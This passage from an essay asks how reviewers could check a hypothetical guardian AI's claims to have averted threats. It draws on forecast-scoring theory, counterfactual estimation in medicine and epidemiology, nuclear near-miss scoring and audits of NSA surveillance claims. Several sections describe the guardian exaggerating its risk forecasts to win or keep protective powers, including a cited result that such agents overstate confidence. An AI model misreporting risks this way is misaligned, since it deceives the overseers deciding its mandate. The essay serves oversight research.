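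Doctors face a version of this problem when they use a model's predictions to choose treatments. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) proves for a simple setting that a model calibrated both before and after doctors start using it has changed no treatment that made a difference. If doctors treat patients with a 40% risk of a heart attack and the treatment works, fewer than 40% will have one, and the model will seem to have overestimated the risk. By the same logic, if a guardian's 40% warnings kept coming true 40% of the time, the forecasts would be accurate but the protection would be worthless.

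Using an accurate forecast can also cause harm. In a hypothetical case that van Amsterdam and colleagues describe, a hospital uses a model to reserve radiotherapy for the cancer patients with the longest predicted survival. Those patients have slow-growing tumours, which respond less well to radiation. Patients with fast-growing tumours lose a treatment that would have helped them and die sooner. The model then separates patients who live longer from those who die sooner even better than before, so reviewers who looked only at its accuracy would keep it.

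### A separate forecast for each action

A conditional forecast avoids the prophet's dilemma by giving a probability for each possible action. In the Covid-19 example, the correct forecast is a 100% chance of a surge without distancing and a 0% chance with it, and it stays correct whatever the officials do. Climate scientists do the same when they give a separate temperature forecast for each emissions scenario. The guardian can say "40% without protection, 1% with it," and both figures can be correct.

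This works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the action. Boeken and colleagues prove that if we know only which things influence which, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist if and only if this condition holds. The condition would fail if terrorists read the guardian's published 40% and postponed their attack, because the announcement would have changed how likely an attack was without protection. To prevent this, reviewers could keep the forecast sealed until the danger had passed. If the public reacts to a warning by staying at home, reviewers could instead treat that reaction as part of the action and ask for a forecast with and without it.

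The action and the outcome must also have no hidden common cause. Suppose the police leave a group alone only when they privately believe it is harmless. Those groups will then rarely cause harm, and the guardian's 40% forecast will look exaggerated even if it was correct for the groups as a whole.

### Why exaggeration costs nothing

A correct answer now exists, but the guardian still needs a reason to give it. If reviewers always choose protection, they never observe what happens without it. The guardian's 1% risk estimate with protection has an expected Brier score of 0.0099, but its 40% estimate without protection is never scored. The guardian could report 90% instead of 40% and get the same score.

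Changing the scoring rule does not help. In 2010, Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved that if the decision-maker always picks one action with certainty, no scoring rule makes honesty the forecaster's uniquely best policy. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) extends the result with a short argument. Two guardians might agree about the protected world, while one believes the risk without protection is 40% and the other believes it is 2%. If nobody ever observes the unprotected world, any report has the same expected score for both guardians. The same report is therefore best for both, and since their beliefs differ, it cannot be an honest report from each of them.

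Lying can even improve the score when the forecast influences the decision. In an example that Boeken and colleagues adapt from Othman and Sandholm, a client must choose between an option that succeeds 50% of the time and one that succeeds 25% of the time. An honest expert sends the client to the first option and expects a Brier score of 0.25. An expert who claims that the first option succeeds only 20% of the time sends the client to the second. That expert expects a better (lower) score of about 0.19, because the second option's results are easier to predict, but the client's chance of success is halved.

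This bias would favour protection, because a world in which harm is rare is easy to predict. Suppose the risk of harm is 5% without protection and 1% with it, and reviewers authorise protection only if the guardian puts the unprotected risk at 10% or more. An honest guardian is not authorised and expects a score of 0.0475, while one that claims 10% is authorised and expects a better score of 0.0099. So even a guardian that cared only about its accuracy score would exaggerate. An interest in power adds a second motive. In *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026) prove that an AI agent rewarded for both calibration and acting without approval will overstate its confidence to clear the approval threshold.

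### Withholding protection at random

Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (2011), found a remedy with two parts. The decision-maker must take every available action with some positive probability, and must divide the score by the probability of the action taken:

penalty = (Brier error of the forecast for the action taken) / (probability of taking that action)

Their 2014 paper compares this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. If some questions are more likely to be marked, students will neglect the others. The assistant can prevent this by giving every question some chance of being marked and giving more weight to those less likely to be marked, so that each student's expected grade is the same as if the assistant had marked everything.

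Suppose reviewers withhold protection at random from one case in 1,000 and multiply the guardian's error in those cases by 1,000. An honest guardian that reports 40% and 1% expects a penalty of 0.24 for the first figure and 0.01 for the second, or 0.25 in total. One that reports 90% and 1% expects 0.49 + 0.01 = 0.50. The exaggeration doubles the expected penalty, however rarely reviewers withhold protection, as long as the multiplier is adjusted to match. The remedy needs this weighting as well as the random withholding. Without the weighting, the exaggeration would add only 0.00025 per case.

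The difficulty is the penalty's high variance. In 999 cases out of 1,000, the honest guardian's penalty is usually close to zero. In the one case where reviewers withhold protection, it is 360 if harm follows and 160 if it doesn't. The variance is about 67, which gives a standard deviation of 8.2, or 33 times the average penalty. Over ten warnings, there is a 99% chance that reviewers never withhold protection, in which case the honest guardian and the exaggerating one receive the same penalties.

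| Share of cases left unprotected | Variance of the honest guardian's penalty | Chance that ten warnings include an unprotected case | Warnings needed, on average, for six unprotected cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.6 | 65% | 60 |
| 1 in 100 | 6.7 | 10% | 600 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 67 | 1% | 6,000 |

The last column matters because six unprotected cases would give reviewers an 80% chance of detecting that a claimed probability of 90% was really 40%. The chance of wrongly accusing an honest guardian would be less than 5%. If protection were withheld once in 1,000 cases, a guardian that handles thousands of minor threats a year could supply six such cases. One that issues ten grave warnings per term would need 600 terms, and if each threat could kill a million people, withholding protection at that rate would cause an average of 390 deaths per warning.

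The scoring must also allow very large penalties. Chen and colleagues prove that the most the decision-maker could have to pay the experts grows without limit as the probability of any action approaches zero. If reviewers capped the guardian's penalty, they would destroy its incentive to be honest. With a cap of 100, the honest guardian would receive a penalty of 100 in every unprotected case, whether or not harm followed. The guardian that claimed 90% would receive a penalty of only 10 when harm followed, and its expected penalty would be 64. A guardian that claimed 0% would have the lowest expected penalty, 40.

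Threatening to withhold protection without ever doing so would avoid the risk, but the threat would probably stop working over time. In Chen and colleagues' model, experts need only believe that every action is possible. A guardian that had watched reviewers choose protection thousands of times in a row would have little reason to keep believing that they might withhold it.

*Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) describes an alternative to random choice. The decision-maker can follow a fixed rule if several forecasters report at once, without seeing each other's reports. Each forecaster is unsure what the others will say, and therefore which action the rule will select. Reviewers could consult several guardians in this way, but the uncertainty would be real only if the other guardians sometimes outvoted a call for protection, and those cases would go unprotected.

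### Scoring results, or subtracting the noise

Boeken and colleagues offer two solutions of their own. The first scores the forecaster by how well things turn out for the decision-maker. Suppose a disaster costs society 100 and protection costs 10. The guardian makes the forecast, and its penalty equals society's loss. If protection leaves a 1% risk, protecting costs 11 on average, so it is worthwhile if the unprotected risk is above 11%. If the unprotected risk is really 5%, an honest guardian expects a penalty of 5, while one that exaggerates to obtain protection expects 11.

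This doesn't require withholding protection at random, and it discourages exaggeration that would lead to the wrong decision. But it leaves the size of the threat untested. If the true risk is 40%, a guardian can report 12%, 40% or 90% and receive the same expected penalty, because reviewers protect in every case. Boeken and colleagues show how to add a small accuracy score that gives the guardian an incentive to report the risk under protection correctly. They also prove that no score can do this for the risk under the action not taken. In a similar approach, Chen and colleagues avoid randomising by asking the expert only to recommend an action.

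The guardian must also care more about the penalty than about its powers. In the 5% example, the penalty for exaggerating is 6, so the guardian will exaggerate if the extra powers are worth more than 6 to it. Chen and colleagues assume that experts have no such preferences. They cite Craig Boutilier's (2012) work on compensating experts for decisions they dislike, but his model assumes that the decision does not affect the event the expert predicts, which is not true of a guardian's decisions. Reviewers may also have nothing to offer that the guardian values as much as its mandate.

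The second solution removes the reward for steering people towards easily predicted outcomes. The expected Brier score includes both the forecaster's error and unavoidable noise of p(1 − p), where p is the true probability. This noise is larger for a 50% risk than for a 1% risk. Reviewers can estimate the noise from the outcomes and subtract it, so a correct forecast has an expected penalty of zero for every action. The estimate needs at least two observed cases for each action they score.

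Unlike the inverse weighting, subtracting the noise doesn't require reviewers to know the exact probability with which they withhold protection. But it still tests the 40% forecast only if they sometimes withhold protection. It also gives unprotected cases no extra weight for being rare, so if reviewers withheld protection once in 1,000 cases, changing the forecast from 40% to 90% would again worsen the guardian's score by just 0.00025 per case.

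Neither solution, then, lets reviewers check the unprotected risk while protecting everyone. Scoring by results can still give the guardian a reason to be honest about whether to act, but the scores are poor evidence of whether it was honest. Suppose a guardian obtained protection against ten imaginary threats. Society would lose 100, the cost of the protection. With ten real threats and the same protection, society would lose 110 on average, because harm occasionally gets through. The guardian that warned of imaginary threats could have reduced its penalty to zero by admitting that there was no danger, but reviewers who see only the record would find that it had done slightly better than the guardian that warned of real ones.

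## Can reviewers estimate the harm that protection averted?

Reviewers who protect everyone can't score a forecast of unprotected harm, but they may still be able to estimate that harm. Doctors, epidemiologists and engineers routinely make such estimates. Their methods differ mainly in how much they assume, and those that assume the least compare protected cases with similar unprotected ones.

### Correct alarms that look false

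As with the heart attack forecasts, a correct medical warning can look false because the treatment worked. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hospital model that predicts dangerous falls in blood pressure in patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The models that prompt the most effective treatment can appear the least accurate, so doctors may stop using them.

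Falling accuracy can be evidence of benefit. Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider a hospital that treated nobody for some condition until it adopted a model, and now treats only the patients the model rates as high-risk. Low-risk patients still go untreated, so their outcomes stay the same. If the model now separates the two groups less well than before, the high-risk patients must be doing better, whereas sharper separation means the treatment is harming them. The inference requires a stable mix of patients and good records from before the hospital adopted the model.

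Such records have another use. Schuler, Bhardwaj and Liu (2020), in *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction*, consider running a model on old cases in which nobody acted on its alarms. A true alarm is then one that harm really followed. If an intervention multiplies every patient's risk by ρ, acting on the alarms would have prevented:

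harm prevented = (1 − ρ) × true alarms

If a model raised 100 true alarms and treatment halves the risk, acting on the alarms would have prevented 50 cases. Even if ρ, the treatment's effect on risk, is unknown, the number of true alarms is an upper limit on the cases prevented, because an alarm system can't prevent harm it didn't predict. The actual benefit may be far lower if the model mostly identifies patients who are too ill for treatment to help. The method also becomes unreliable when a model gives repeated warnings, because acting on the first would have changed everything the old records show after it.

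Reviewers could test a guardian AI on archives from before its mandate, provided it hadn't learned from its training data how each case ended. The test would give an upper limit on how many of those past attacks the AI could have stopped. It wouldn't show whether the ten threats the AI has warned about since its mandate began were real.

### Weighting the patients whom nobody treated

Once a hospital acts on its model, the remaining evidence about untreated risk comes from patients who still went untreated. They are rarely typical, because doctors tend to treat the sickest. Inverse probability weighting corrects for this by giving each untreated patient more weight the rarer it was for someone in that condition to go untreated.

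Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, and its model correctly estimates the risk without treatment at 60% for severe cases and 10% for mild ones. Doctors treat 90% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones.

| Group | Patients | Left untreated | Harmed among the untreated | Weight of each untreated patient | Estimated harm if nobody were treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 500 | 50 | 30 | 10 | 300 |
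| Mild | 500 | 400 | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |

If 45 of the treated severe patients and 5 of the treated mild ones also come to harm, the hospital has 120 cases of harm in all. The weighted estimate correctly gives 350 cases without treatment, so treatment averted 230. The model's forecasts also add up to 350, but they would appear about three times too high if compared with the 120 cases that occurred. The rate among untreated patients would also mislead, because 70 of those 450 patients came to harm, or 16%, while the rate among all patients would have been 35% without treatment.

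The same weights can go into the Brier score:

weighted Brier score = (1/n) Σ (u / w) × (p − y)²

Here n is the number of patients, u is 1 for an untreated patient and 0 for a treated one, and w is the probability that a patient in that condition goes untreated. As in the ordinary Brier score, p is the forecast and y is the outcome, though here the forecast is of untreated risk. Chen and colleagues' remedy for dishonest forecasts also divides by a probability, but the decision-maker sets that probability, whereas a hospital has to estimate it from its records.

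The correct model has a weighted score of 0.165. A model that exaggerated the severe risk as 90% would score worse, at 0.21, so the weighted score reveals the exaggeration. Suppose a rival model forecasts 15% for severe cases and 9% for mild ones, the rates of harm in each group under current treatment. If the hospital ignored treatment and scored both models on what happened to all 1,000 patients, the rival would score much better than the correct model, at 0.105 against 0.206. Doctors who then trusted the rival might stop treating severe patients. On the weighted score, the rival does much worse than the correct model, at 0.266 against 0.165.

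These results depend on three assumptions. The first is that the records include everything that affected both the choice of treatment and the outcome. Suppose doctors left those 50 severe patients untreated because they looked healthier at the bedside, but nobody recorded that. If only 20 came to harm, the hospital would estimate that treatment averted 140 cases, when the true figure was 240.

Every kind of patient must also have some chance of going untreated. If doctors had left only one severe patient untreated, that patient would have counted 500 times, and the estimate for the whole group would have been either zero or 500. If they had left none untreated, there would have been no estimate. Finally, treating one patient must not change what happens to another. That assumption is reasonable for heart attacks but not for infections, and it is doubtful for attacks, because attackers may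 move on to an unprotected target.

### How well the weighting works

Researchers can test these estimators on simulated patients, because they can also simulate what would have happened to each patient without treatment. Boyer, Dahabreh and Steingrimsson (2025), in *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models*, compared an ordinary model with one designed to predict untreated outcomes. The ordinary model looked better when scored on the outcomes that occurred, with a mean squared error of 2.9 against 5.5. But in an untreated population, its true error was 3.6 and the other model's was 1.0. Over 10,000 simulations, the weighted estimates of these errors averaged exactly the true values.

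That experiment used the right formula for who got treated. In a second experiment, where the true Brier score was 0.211, weights from a wrong formula gave 0.221, which was less accurate than the 0.207 obtained by ignoring treatment altogether. Boyer and colleagues therefore recommend a "doubly robust" estimator, which combines the weights with a second model that predicts the size of the forecast errors. In large samples, it gives the right answer if either component is correct. In the simulations, it stayed within 0.001 of the true score when one of them was wrong.

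With real patients, nobody knows the true value. Boyer and colleagues used data on 4,149 Americans to estimate how well a model would predict heart disease and stroke if nobody took statins (drugs that lower cholesterol). The weighted estimate of the model's Brier score was 0.109, the doubly robust estimate was 0.090, and a third estimate, from the model of forecast errors alone, was 0.086. The three should roughly agree if their components are correct, so the spread suggests that at least one component was wrong. But all three were well above the 0.069 that came from ignoring statins, so by any of them the usual method made the model look too good.

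*Prediction under interventions* (Keogh and van Geloven, 2023) extends the weighting to patients who start treatment at different times. The method follows each patient until they depart from the treatment plan in question, then gives more weight to similar patients who kept to it. One simulation resembles the problem of an exaggerating guardian AI, because it tested a model trained on a higher-risk population, which therefore overstated everyone's risk. The weighted measures detected the overstatement, but a simple comparison with the patients who happened to go untreated wrongly suggested that the model was better than assigning everyone the average risk.

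Keogh and van Geloven also deliberately broke the assumptions. The weighted estimates became biased, but in 58 of 64 comparisons they were still less biased than the simple method's estimates. They also applied the weighting to 43,190 people on the US waiting list for liver transplants. Their models predicted that 54.1% would die or become too ill for a transplant within three years if they never received a liver, compared with 11.7% if they received one immediately. The weighted outcomes were within about 2% of the first prediction and 6% of the second. The waiting list suits this method because livers are scarce, which leaves many very sick people without one, and because doctors record patients' condition in detail.

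### The ozone layer without a treaty

Some protection covers everyone, so reviewers have no unprotected group for comparison. The Montreal Protocol protected the whole planet's ozone layer, so to estimate what it prevented, scientists have to simulate a world without it, which they call the "world avoided".

Paul Newman of NASA and colleagues published the best-known simulation in 2009, in *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?* They let production of ozone-destroying chemicals grow by 3% a year. In the simulation, two-thirds of the ozone that existed in 1980 was gone by 2065.

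This result deserves considerable trust, although nobody will observe that world. Chemists have measured the relevant reactions in laboratories. In 1987, measurements from research aircraft in the Antarctic ozone hole showed that ozone was low where a reactive form of chlorine was high. Scientists can also test this type of model by running it with actual emissions and comparing the results with decades of satellite measurements. The simulation of the avoided world uses the same chemistry and changes only the emissions.

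The weakest assumption is the 3% growth rate, which is a guess about business. But halving it would only double the time production took to reach any given level. The model's later decades also involve conditions that no instrument has recorded. Critics can reasonably dispute the date of the collapse, but they would have to reject well-tested chemistry to deny that continued growth in emissions would have done severe damage.

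### Two estimates of the lives that vaccines saved

Estimates of deaths averted by Covid-19 vaccines depend much more on human behaviour, and they vary widely. In *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022) estimated that vaccines averted 14.4 million deaths between December 2020 and December 2021, based on officially reported Covid deaths in 185 countries and territories. Many countries miss a large share of deaths, so the researchers also used excess deaths (deaths from all causes above the number expected in a normal year), which raised the estimate to 19.8 million.

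In *Global estimates of lives and life-years saved by COVID-19 vaccination during 2020-2024* (2025), Ioannidis, Pezzullo and colleagues estimated that vaccination had saved 2.5 million lives by October 2024, with a range of 1.4 to 4.0 million. About 1.4 million of those lives were saved after November 2021, when the milder Omicron variant took over. That leaves 1.1 million for roughly the period that Watson and colleagues studied, and the lower of Watson's two figures is 13 times as large.

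Watson and colleagues built an epidemic model for each country and adjusted it until it reproduced the recorded deaths. From this they estimated how readily the virus would have spread at each point in time if nobody had been immune, given the lockdowns, masks and caution at that point. They then ran each model again with the same estimates but no vaccines, and used the difference between the two death tolls to estimate how many deaths the vaccines averted.

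Ioannidis and colleagues used multiplication instead. For each age group:

lives saved = people vaccinated × share who would have been infected × fatality rate × vaccine effectiveness

For the period before Omicron, they assumed that 20% of people would have been infected without vaccines and that vaccination cut the risk of death by 75%. They counted people vaccinated after an infection separately, with a much smaller benefit. They attribute the gap partly to the high fatality rates, especially for old people, and high vaccine effectiveness in Watson's model, and partly to the general unreliability of epidemic models.

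In the formula, perfect vaccines would raise the 1.1 million by only a third. Assuming that everyone would otherwise have caught the virus would multiply the result by another five. Together, these changes give about 7.2 million, still only half of 14.4 million. So the two studies must also differ about fatality rates, who was vaccinated, or the deaths that vaccines prevented by slowing the spread. Ioannidis and colleagues leave out this last benefit, arguing that protection against infection was modest and faded quickly. But in the version of Watson's model that uses excess deaths, that benefit accounts for only 21% of the lives saved, so it can't explain the remaining difference by itself.

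The estimate also depends on assumptions about behaviour. Many rich countries lifted restrictions because most people had been vaccinated, and the virus then spread more readily. Watson's counterfactual keeps that freer behaviour but removes the vaccines, which produces an enormous epidemic. Without vaccines, governments would probably have kept more restrictions, and frightened people would have stayed at home. Watson and colleagues acknowledge that they made no adjustment for this because nobody could predict the response. Their figure therefore estimates how many people would have died if everyone had behaved as they did but without vaccines. On a more realistic counterfactual, part of the vaccines' benefit was that people could go out again.

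Ioannidis's estimate also has weak points. It assumes a 20% infection rate, which the researchers say could be anywhere from 10% to 40%, and most of its other inputs come from rich countries. When they varied two inputs at once, their range widened to between 1 and 6 million.

Other studies suggest that Watson's figures are high as estimates of what would really have happened without vaccines, and that 1.1 million may be too low. In Watson's lower estimate, 3.7 million people died in the first year despite the vaccines, so vaccination prevented 79% of the deaths that would have occurred without it. If it saved only 1.1 million lives, the share was 23%. *Estimated number of deaths directly averted in people 60 years and older* used weekly death reports and vaccination rates from 33 European-region countries and put the share at 51%, with a range of 23% to 62%. Older Europeans were among the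 first to be vaccinated, and only 38% of people in Watson's countries were fully vaccinated by the end of the first year, so it is hard to see how the worldwide share could have been 79% unless the counterfactual included a much larger epidemic. A working paper on death rates in 141 countries estimated that vaccines had saved 2.4 million lives by August 2021, according to CIDRAP's *Global COVID vaccination saved 2.4 million lives in first 8 months*. These studies cover shorter periods or fewer people than Watson's.

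The published margins of error don't reflect this disagreement. Watson's 95% intervals run from 13.7 to 15.9 million for reported deaths and from 19.1 to 20.4 million for excess deaths, so the two don't overlap. Each interval measures the uncertainty that remains if the model and its counterfactual are right. Later work can repeat this false precision. Benjamin, Barnsley and colleagues (2026), in *Global return-on-investment of COVID-19 vaccines in the first year*, start from Watson's results and calculate that each dollar spent on the vaccines returned between $59.70 and $809. They test many sources of uncertainty but keep the same counterfactual.

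Even so, a large error may not change the decision. If every benefit were 13 times smaller, the lowest return would still be about $4.60 per dollar. Both camps also accept that the virus was deadly and that the vaccines prevented many deaths, because they could count the victims and observe how vaccinated people fared. If a threat was imaginary, protection against it averted no harm, but a model that assumes the threat was real cannot produce an estimate of zero.

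### Scoring a near miss

A near miss supplies part of the missing evidence because an accident has begun, and reviewers need to estimate only its last steps. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has used this idea since 1979 in its accident sequence precursor programme. A precursor is an event or fault that could have led to the reactor core overheating and being damaged.

NRC analysts take what went wrong as given and calculate the probability that the remaining safeguards would have failed too. Suppose a storm cuts a plant's outside power and one of its two backup generators doesn't start. If the other generator has a 5% chance of failing, and operators would then have a 10% chance of not restoring power in time, the conditional probability of core damage is 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.5%. The programme records events and faults that score at least one in a million and calls those that reach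 one in a thousand "significant".

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a stainless-steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick held back the high-pressure water. The lining hadn't burst, and the plant had never had a major accident. The NRC calculated that this damage, together with other faults at the plant, had raised the probability of core damage over a year by about 6 in 1,000.

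So the people who found the hole could claim to have removed a 0.6% chance of a serious accident, which is much less than averting a meltdown. A guardian AI that claims to have averted ten catastrophes could be scored the same way. If each of the ten threats had a 5% chance of ending in catastrophe, the guardian would have averted half a catastrophe on average.

The scores are only as accurate as the probabilities estimated for the steps that didn't happen. Power companies test backup generators regularly, so analysts know roughly how often the generators fail to start. Corroded reactor lids are much rarer, so the Davis-Besse analysts had to rely on engineering calculations of when the lining would burst. The NRC guards against flattering results by requiring plants to report specified types of event, so they can't submit only the ones that suit them, and by maintaining its own risk models.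 Reviewers of a guardian AI would have no test data comparable to the generators' for estimating the death toll in the pandemic example.

### Why an average can't identify the cases that protection saved

Even a perfect comparison between protected and unprotected cases shows only the total harm in each group. Suppose two groups of laboratories are alike except that one is protected, and harm strikes 30% of the unprotected laboratories and 5% of the protected ones. Protection then saved at least 25 in every 100.

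Protection can also cause harm, for example if a security system traps staff during a fire. If it never does, the 5 laboratories that suffer harm with protection are among the 30 that would have suffered it anyway, and protection saved the other 25. At the opposite extreme, those 5 would all have been safe without protection. It then saved all 30 of the vulnerable laboratories and harmed 5 others. Both accounts fit the same data. Jin Tian and Judea Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of causation*, prove the general limits:

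P(harm without protection) − P(harm with protection) ≤ P(saved) ≤ the smaller of P(harm without protection) and P(no harm with protection)

With these figures, the share saved is between 25% and 30%, but the range can be much wider with other figures. If harm struck half of each group, protection might have made no difference to any laboratory, or it might have saved half of them and caused harm to the other half.

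Even when reviewers know roughly how many laboratories protection saved, they can't be sure which ones. Of 100 protected laboratories, 95 came through unharmed, and protection saved between 25 and 30 of those. The probability that it saved any given one of the 95 is therefore between 26% and 32%. A protector who claims to have saved a particular laboratory is probably wrong, even though the programme as a whole works very well.

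More detail about each laboratory can improve these estimates. Suppose reviewers discover that all of the harm, with or without protection, falls on 40 laboratories with an old ventilation system. Under protection, 35 of those 40 are unharmed, and the number saved is still between 25 and 30. The probability that protection saved a given one of the 35 is now between 71% and 86%, while for each of the other 60 laboratories it is zero.

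### Applying the methods to ten warnings

These methods could work reasonably well for a guardian AI's routine tasks. If it flags thousands of suspicious shipments a year and the police lack the staff to inspect them all, reviewers can use the uninspected ones to estimate how much harm the inspections prevented. They need to know why the police skipped each shipment, because the estimate would be biased if officers skipped the ones they thought were safe. Choosing at random which shipments to leave uninspected would avoid this problem.

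The guardian acted on all ten grave warnings, so the probability of going unprotected was zero and the weighting cannot be applied. Reviewers could look to countries that have no guardian, but, as with Italy's Y2K repairs, nobody would know how exposed or how protected those countries really were. The ten warnings also do not form a group with a known rate of harm. An engineered pathogen, an attack on the power grid and a plot to seize weapons have too little in common for the outcome of one to indicate the risk of another, so reviewers have no equivalent of the 30% and 5% from which to calculate limits.

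Reviewers must then rely on models, and the only model of an engineered pandemic they have may be the guardian's own. Even for a disease that had already killed millions, two groups of scientists working in public produced estimates that differed by a factor of 13. If a guardian's model multiplies the number of people exposed by the share infected and the fatality rate, and each input is three times too high, the estimate of lives saved will be 27 times too high, though each input might look defensible on its own. Reviewers could discover the error only if somebody else estimated the same inputs from data that the guardian didn't supply.

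## Can reviewers judge claimed successes case by case?

The guardian AI's ten grave warnings have too little in common for a statistical estimate, but reviewers can examine the file on each one and ask what would have happened if the guardian had not acted. Two long disputes show how such an audit can go, one over the US government's claim that its surveillance stopped terrorist plots, and the other over political scientists' claim that military threats prevented wars.

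### Five questions about one warning

"We stopped an attack" combines several claims, and a protector with strong evidence for one of them may treat it as evidence for all of them. In the laboratory case, where the guardian sent police to seize a pathogen, reviewers would have to answer five questions. The probabilities below are invented, and each is conditional on a "yes" to every question above it.

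| Question | Where reviewers could look | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Did the plan or hazard exist? | Seized material, messages | 95% |
| Could it have succeeded? | Laboratory tests, the group's equipment and skill | 60% |
| Would the group have gone ahead? | Purchases, rehearsals, private messages | 50% |
| Did the guardian's action stop it? | Dated logs of who knew what, and when | 90% |
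| Would everyone else have failed to stop it? | Files of the police and other agencies | 50% |

Multiplying the probabilities up to and including the one for the group's intentions gives a 28.5% chance that the attack would have happened if nobody had intervened. Multiplying all five gives about a 13% chance that the guardian was needed. Over ten such warnings, reviewers would expect about three real threats and about one that would have done harm without the guardian.

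Finding that the threat was real therefore doesn't establish that the power was needed, and a decision about renewal depends on that need. Suppose the guardian found the laboratory by reading everybody's messages and ended the threat with a raid, but a supplier had already reported the group's orders to the police. The power to read everybody's messages would have added nothing, even though the threat was real.

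### How the count of 54 shrank

In June 2013, newspapers began publishing secret documents from Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA). The documents revealed two programmes. Under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, the NSA collected records of nearly all the calls that certain American telephone companies handled, including the numbers, times and durations but not the conversations. Analysts started from a number with a suspected link to terrorism and retrieved its contacts, their contacts, and their contacts' contacts. Under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), the agency obtained the content of foreigners' communications from American companies.

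The NSA's director, Keith Alexander, defended both programmes by saying they had helped disrupt 54 terrorist plots or activities. Many politicians repeated this as 54 attacks thwarted, but the number fell each time somebody asked a more precise question.

| What the number counts | Cases |
|---|---|
| Cases to which either programme contributed | 54 |
| Cases that Alexander called disrupted plots | 42 |
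| Cases with a link to the United States | 13 |
| Cases to which the telephone records contributed | 12 |
| Cases that depended on the telephone records, by the NSA's account | 1 or 2 |

The other 12 of the 54 cases concerned support for terrorism, such as sending money. Alexander agreed that the 54 were not all plots when Senator Patrick Leahy questioned him that October. The clearest case that depended on the telephone records was that of Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego taxi driver who had sent about $8,500 to the Somali militant group al-Shabaab but had not planned an attack.

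Even a case that involved a target could be weak. Officials said surveillance had stopped a plan to bomb the New York Stock Exchange. According to the prosecutors' own court filing, a man had visited the exchange and written a one-page report about it, but the contact who had asked for the report was dissatisfied and threw it away. A plan of some kind had existed, but there was little sign that anyone was still pursuing it.

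The most thorough review came from the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a bipartisan, five-member body within the executive branch. Its chairman, Medine (2014), told Congress in *Statement of David Medine* that members received classified briefings from the NSA, the FBI, the CIA and other agencies, watched a demonstration of the telephone programme, and read secret court opinions, inspectors' reports and documents on the programme's effectiveness. They then sent the agencies a draft of their analysis of effectiveness, without the conclusions, so that the agencies could correct factual mistakes, but nobody outside the board reviewed the substance.

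In its January 2014 report, the board asked whether the telephone records had made "a concrete difference" to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. It found no case involving a threat to the United States in which they had, and it knew of no case in which they had directly helped to uncover an unknown plot or disrupt an attack. The records had arguably helped to identify one unknown suspect, Moalin, but the board thought the FBI might have found him anyway. The NSA and the board were looking at the same 12 cases, all of which count as successes if the records only had to contribute, though none do if the records had to change the outcome.

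The board voted three to two to recommend ending the programme. Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook dissented, although Medine notes that they joined ten of the twelve recommendations. Brand argued that it was wrong to judge a preventive programme only by whether it had already been the key to stopping an attack. Cook thought the majority defined usefulness too narrowly, since the records could also help investigators set priorities or establish that a foreign plot had no American branch.

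Brand's argument has some merit, because the board had only about seven years of operation to examine. If the programme was decisive in one case a year on average, the chance of seven years without such a case would be about 0.1%. If it was decisive in one case a decade, the chance would be about 50%. The board's finding is therefore strong evidence against the impression that officials gave in 2013, but weak evidence against a programme that might stop one major attack in a generation. However, the same argument could be used to defend any power that had never achieved anything. Anyone who relies on it has to explain, on grounds other than the record, why this power is likely to succeed in future.

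Later evidence supported the majority. In 2015 Congress ended the bulk collection and left the records with the telephone companies, which had to search them on request. The board found in 2020 that this narrower system had cost about $100 million over four years and had only twice given the FBI information it did not already have. That year a federal appeals court ruled on Moalin's case after reading the classified file. The judges wrote that if officials' public statements had suggested that the telephone records were important to the case, the file contradicted this.

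### A better result for Section 702

Six months after reporting that the telephone records programme had little value, the same board judged Section 702 much more favourably. In about 30 of the cases it reviewed, surveillance under Section 702 had first led investigators to unknown terrorists or plots, and in about 20 it had supported an existing investigation. The board counted well over a hundred arrests. Because the same members judged the two programmes so differently, it is hard to dismiss their findings as deference to the NSA or hostility to surveillance.

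The best-known success is the case of Najibullah Zazi, who planned to bomb the New York subway in 2009. The NSA was monitoring an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan under Section 702 when it intercepted a message from Zazi asking for help with making explosives. That message led investigators to him. Zazi had trained with al-Qaeda, made explosives and driven to New York before he realised that the FBI was following him. He was carrying out a real plan that could have worked.

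Even so, the case doesn't fully establish that Section 702 was needed. Press reports in 2013 said that British police had found the courier's email address during an earlier investigation. If so, the US government might have been able to get an individual court order to monitor it. But applying for an individual order takes time, and Section 702 lets agencies start quickly and with less evidence. To decide whether Section 702 was needed, an auditor would have to know what evidence the agencies could have shown a judge before Zazi wrote to the courier.

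### Reviewers who lost their independence

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's latest assessment carries less authority because its staff wrote it and no board with a quorum voted on it. President Trump had dismissed the three Democratic members in January 2025, leaving only Beth Williams, a Republican. The assessment, *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), concludes that the country is "safer with it than without it".

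The staff support this partly by citing how often the programme is used. In 2025, 63% of the articles in the President's Daily Brief, the intelligence summary prepared for the president, contained NSA information from Section 702, up from 59% in 2024. This shows that analysts rely on the programme, but not how often they would have learned the same thing from another source. Some articles, such as one about a foreign government's negotiating position, may also have no connection with averting harm. The staff also refer to threats to life and infrastructure that officials "thwarted or averted in part" because of searches for Americans' communications. The words "in part" leave open whether the outcome depended on the searches, the same question the board asked about the telephone records in 2014.

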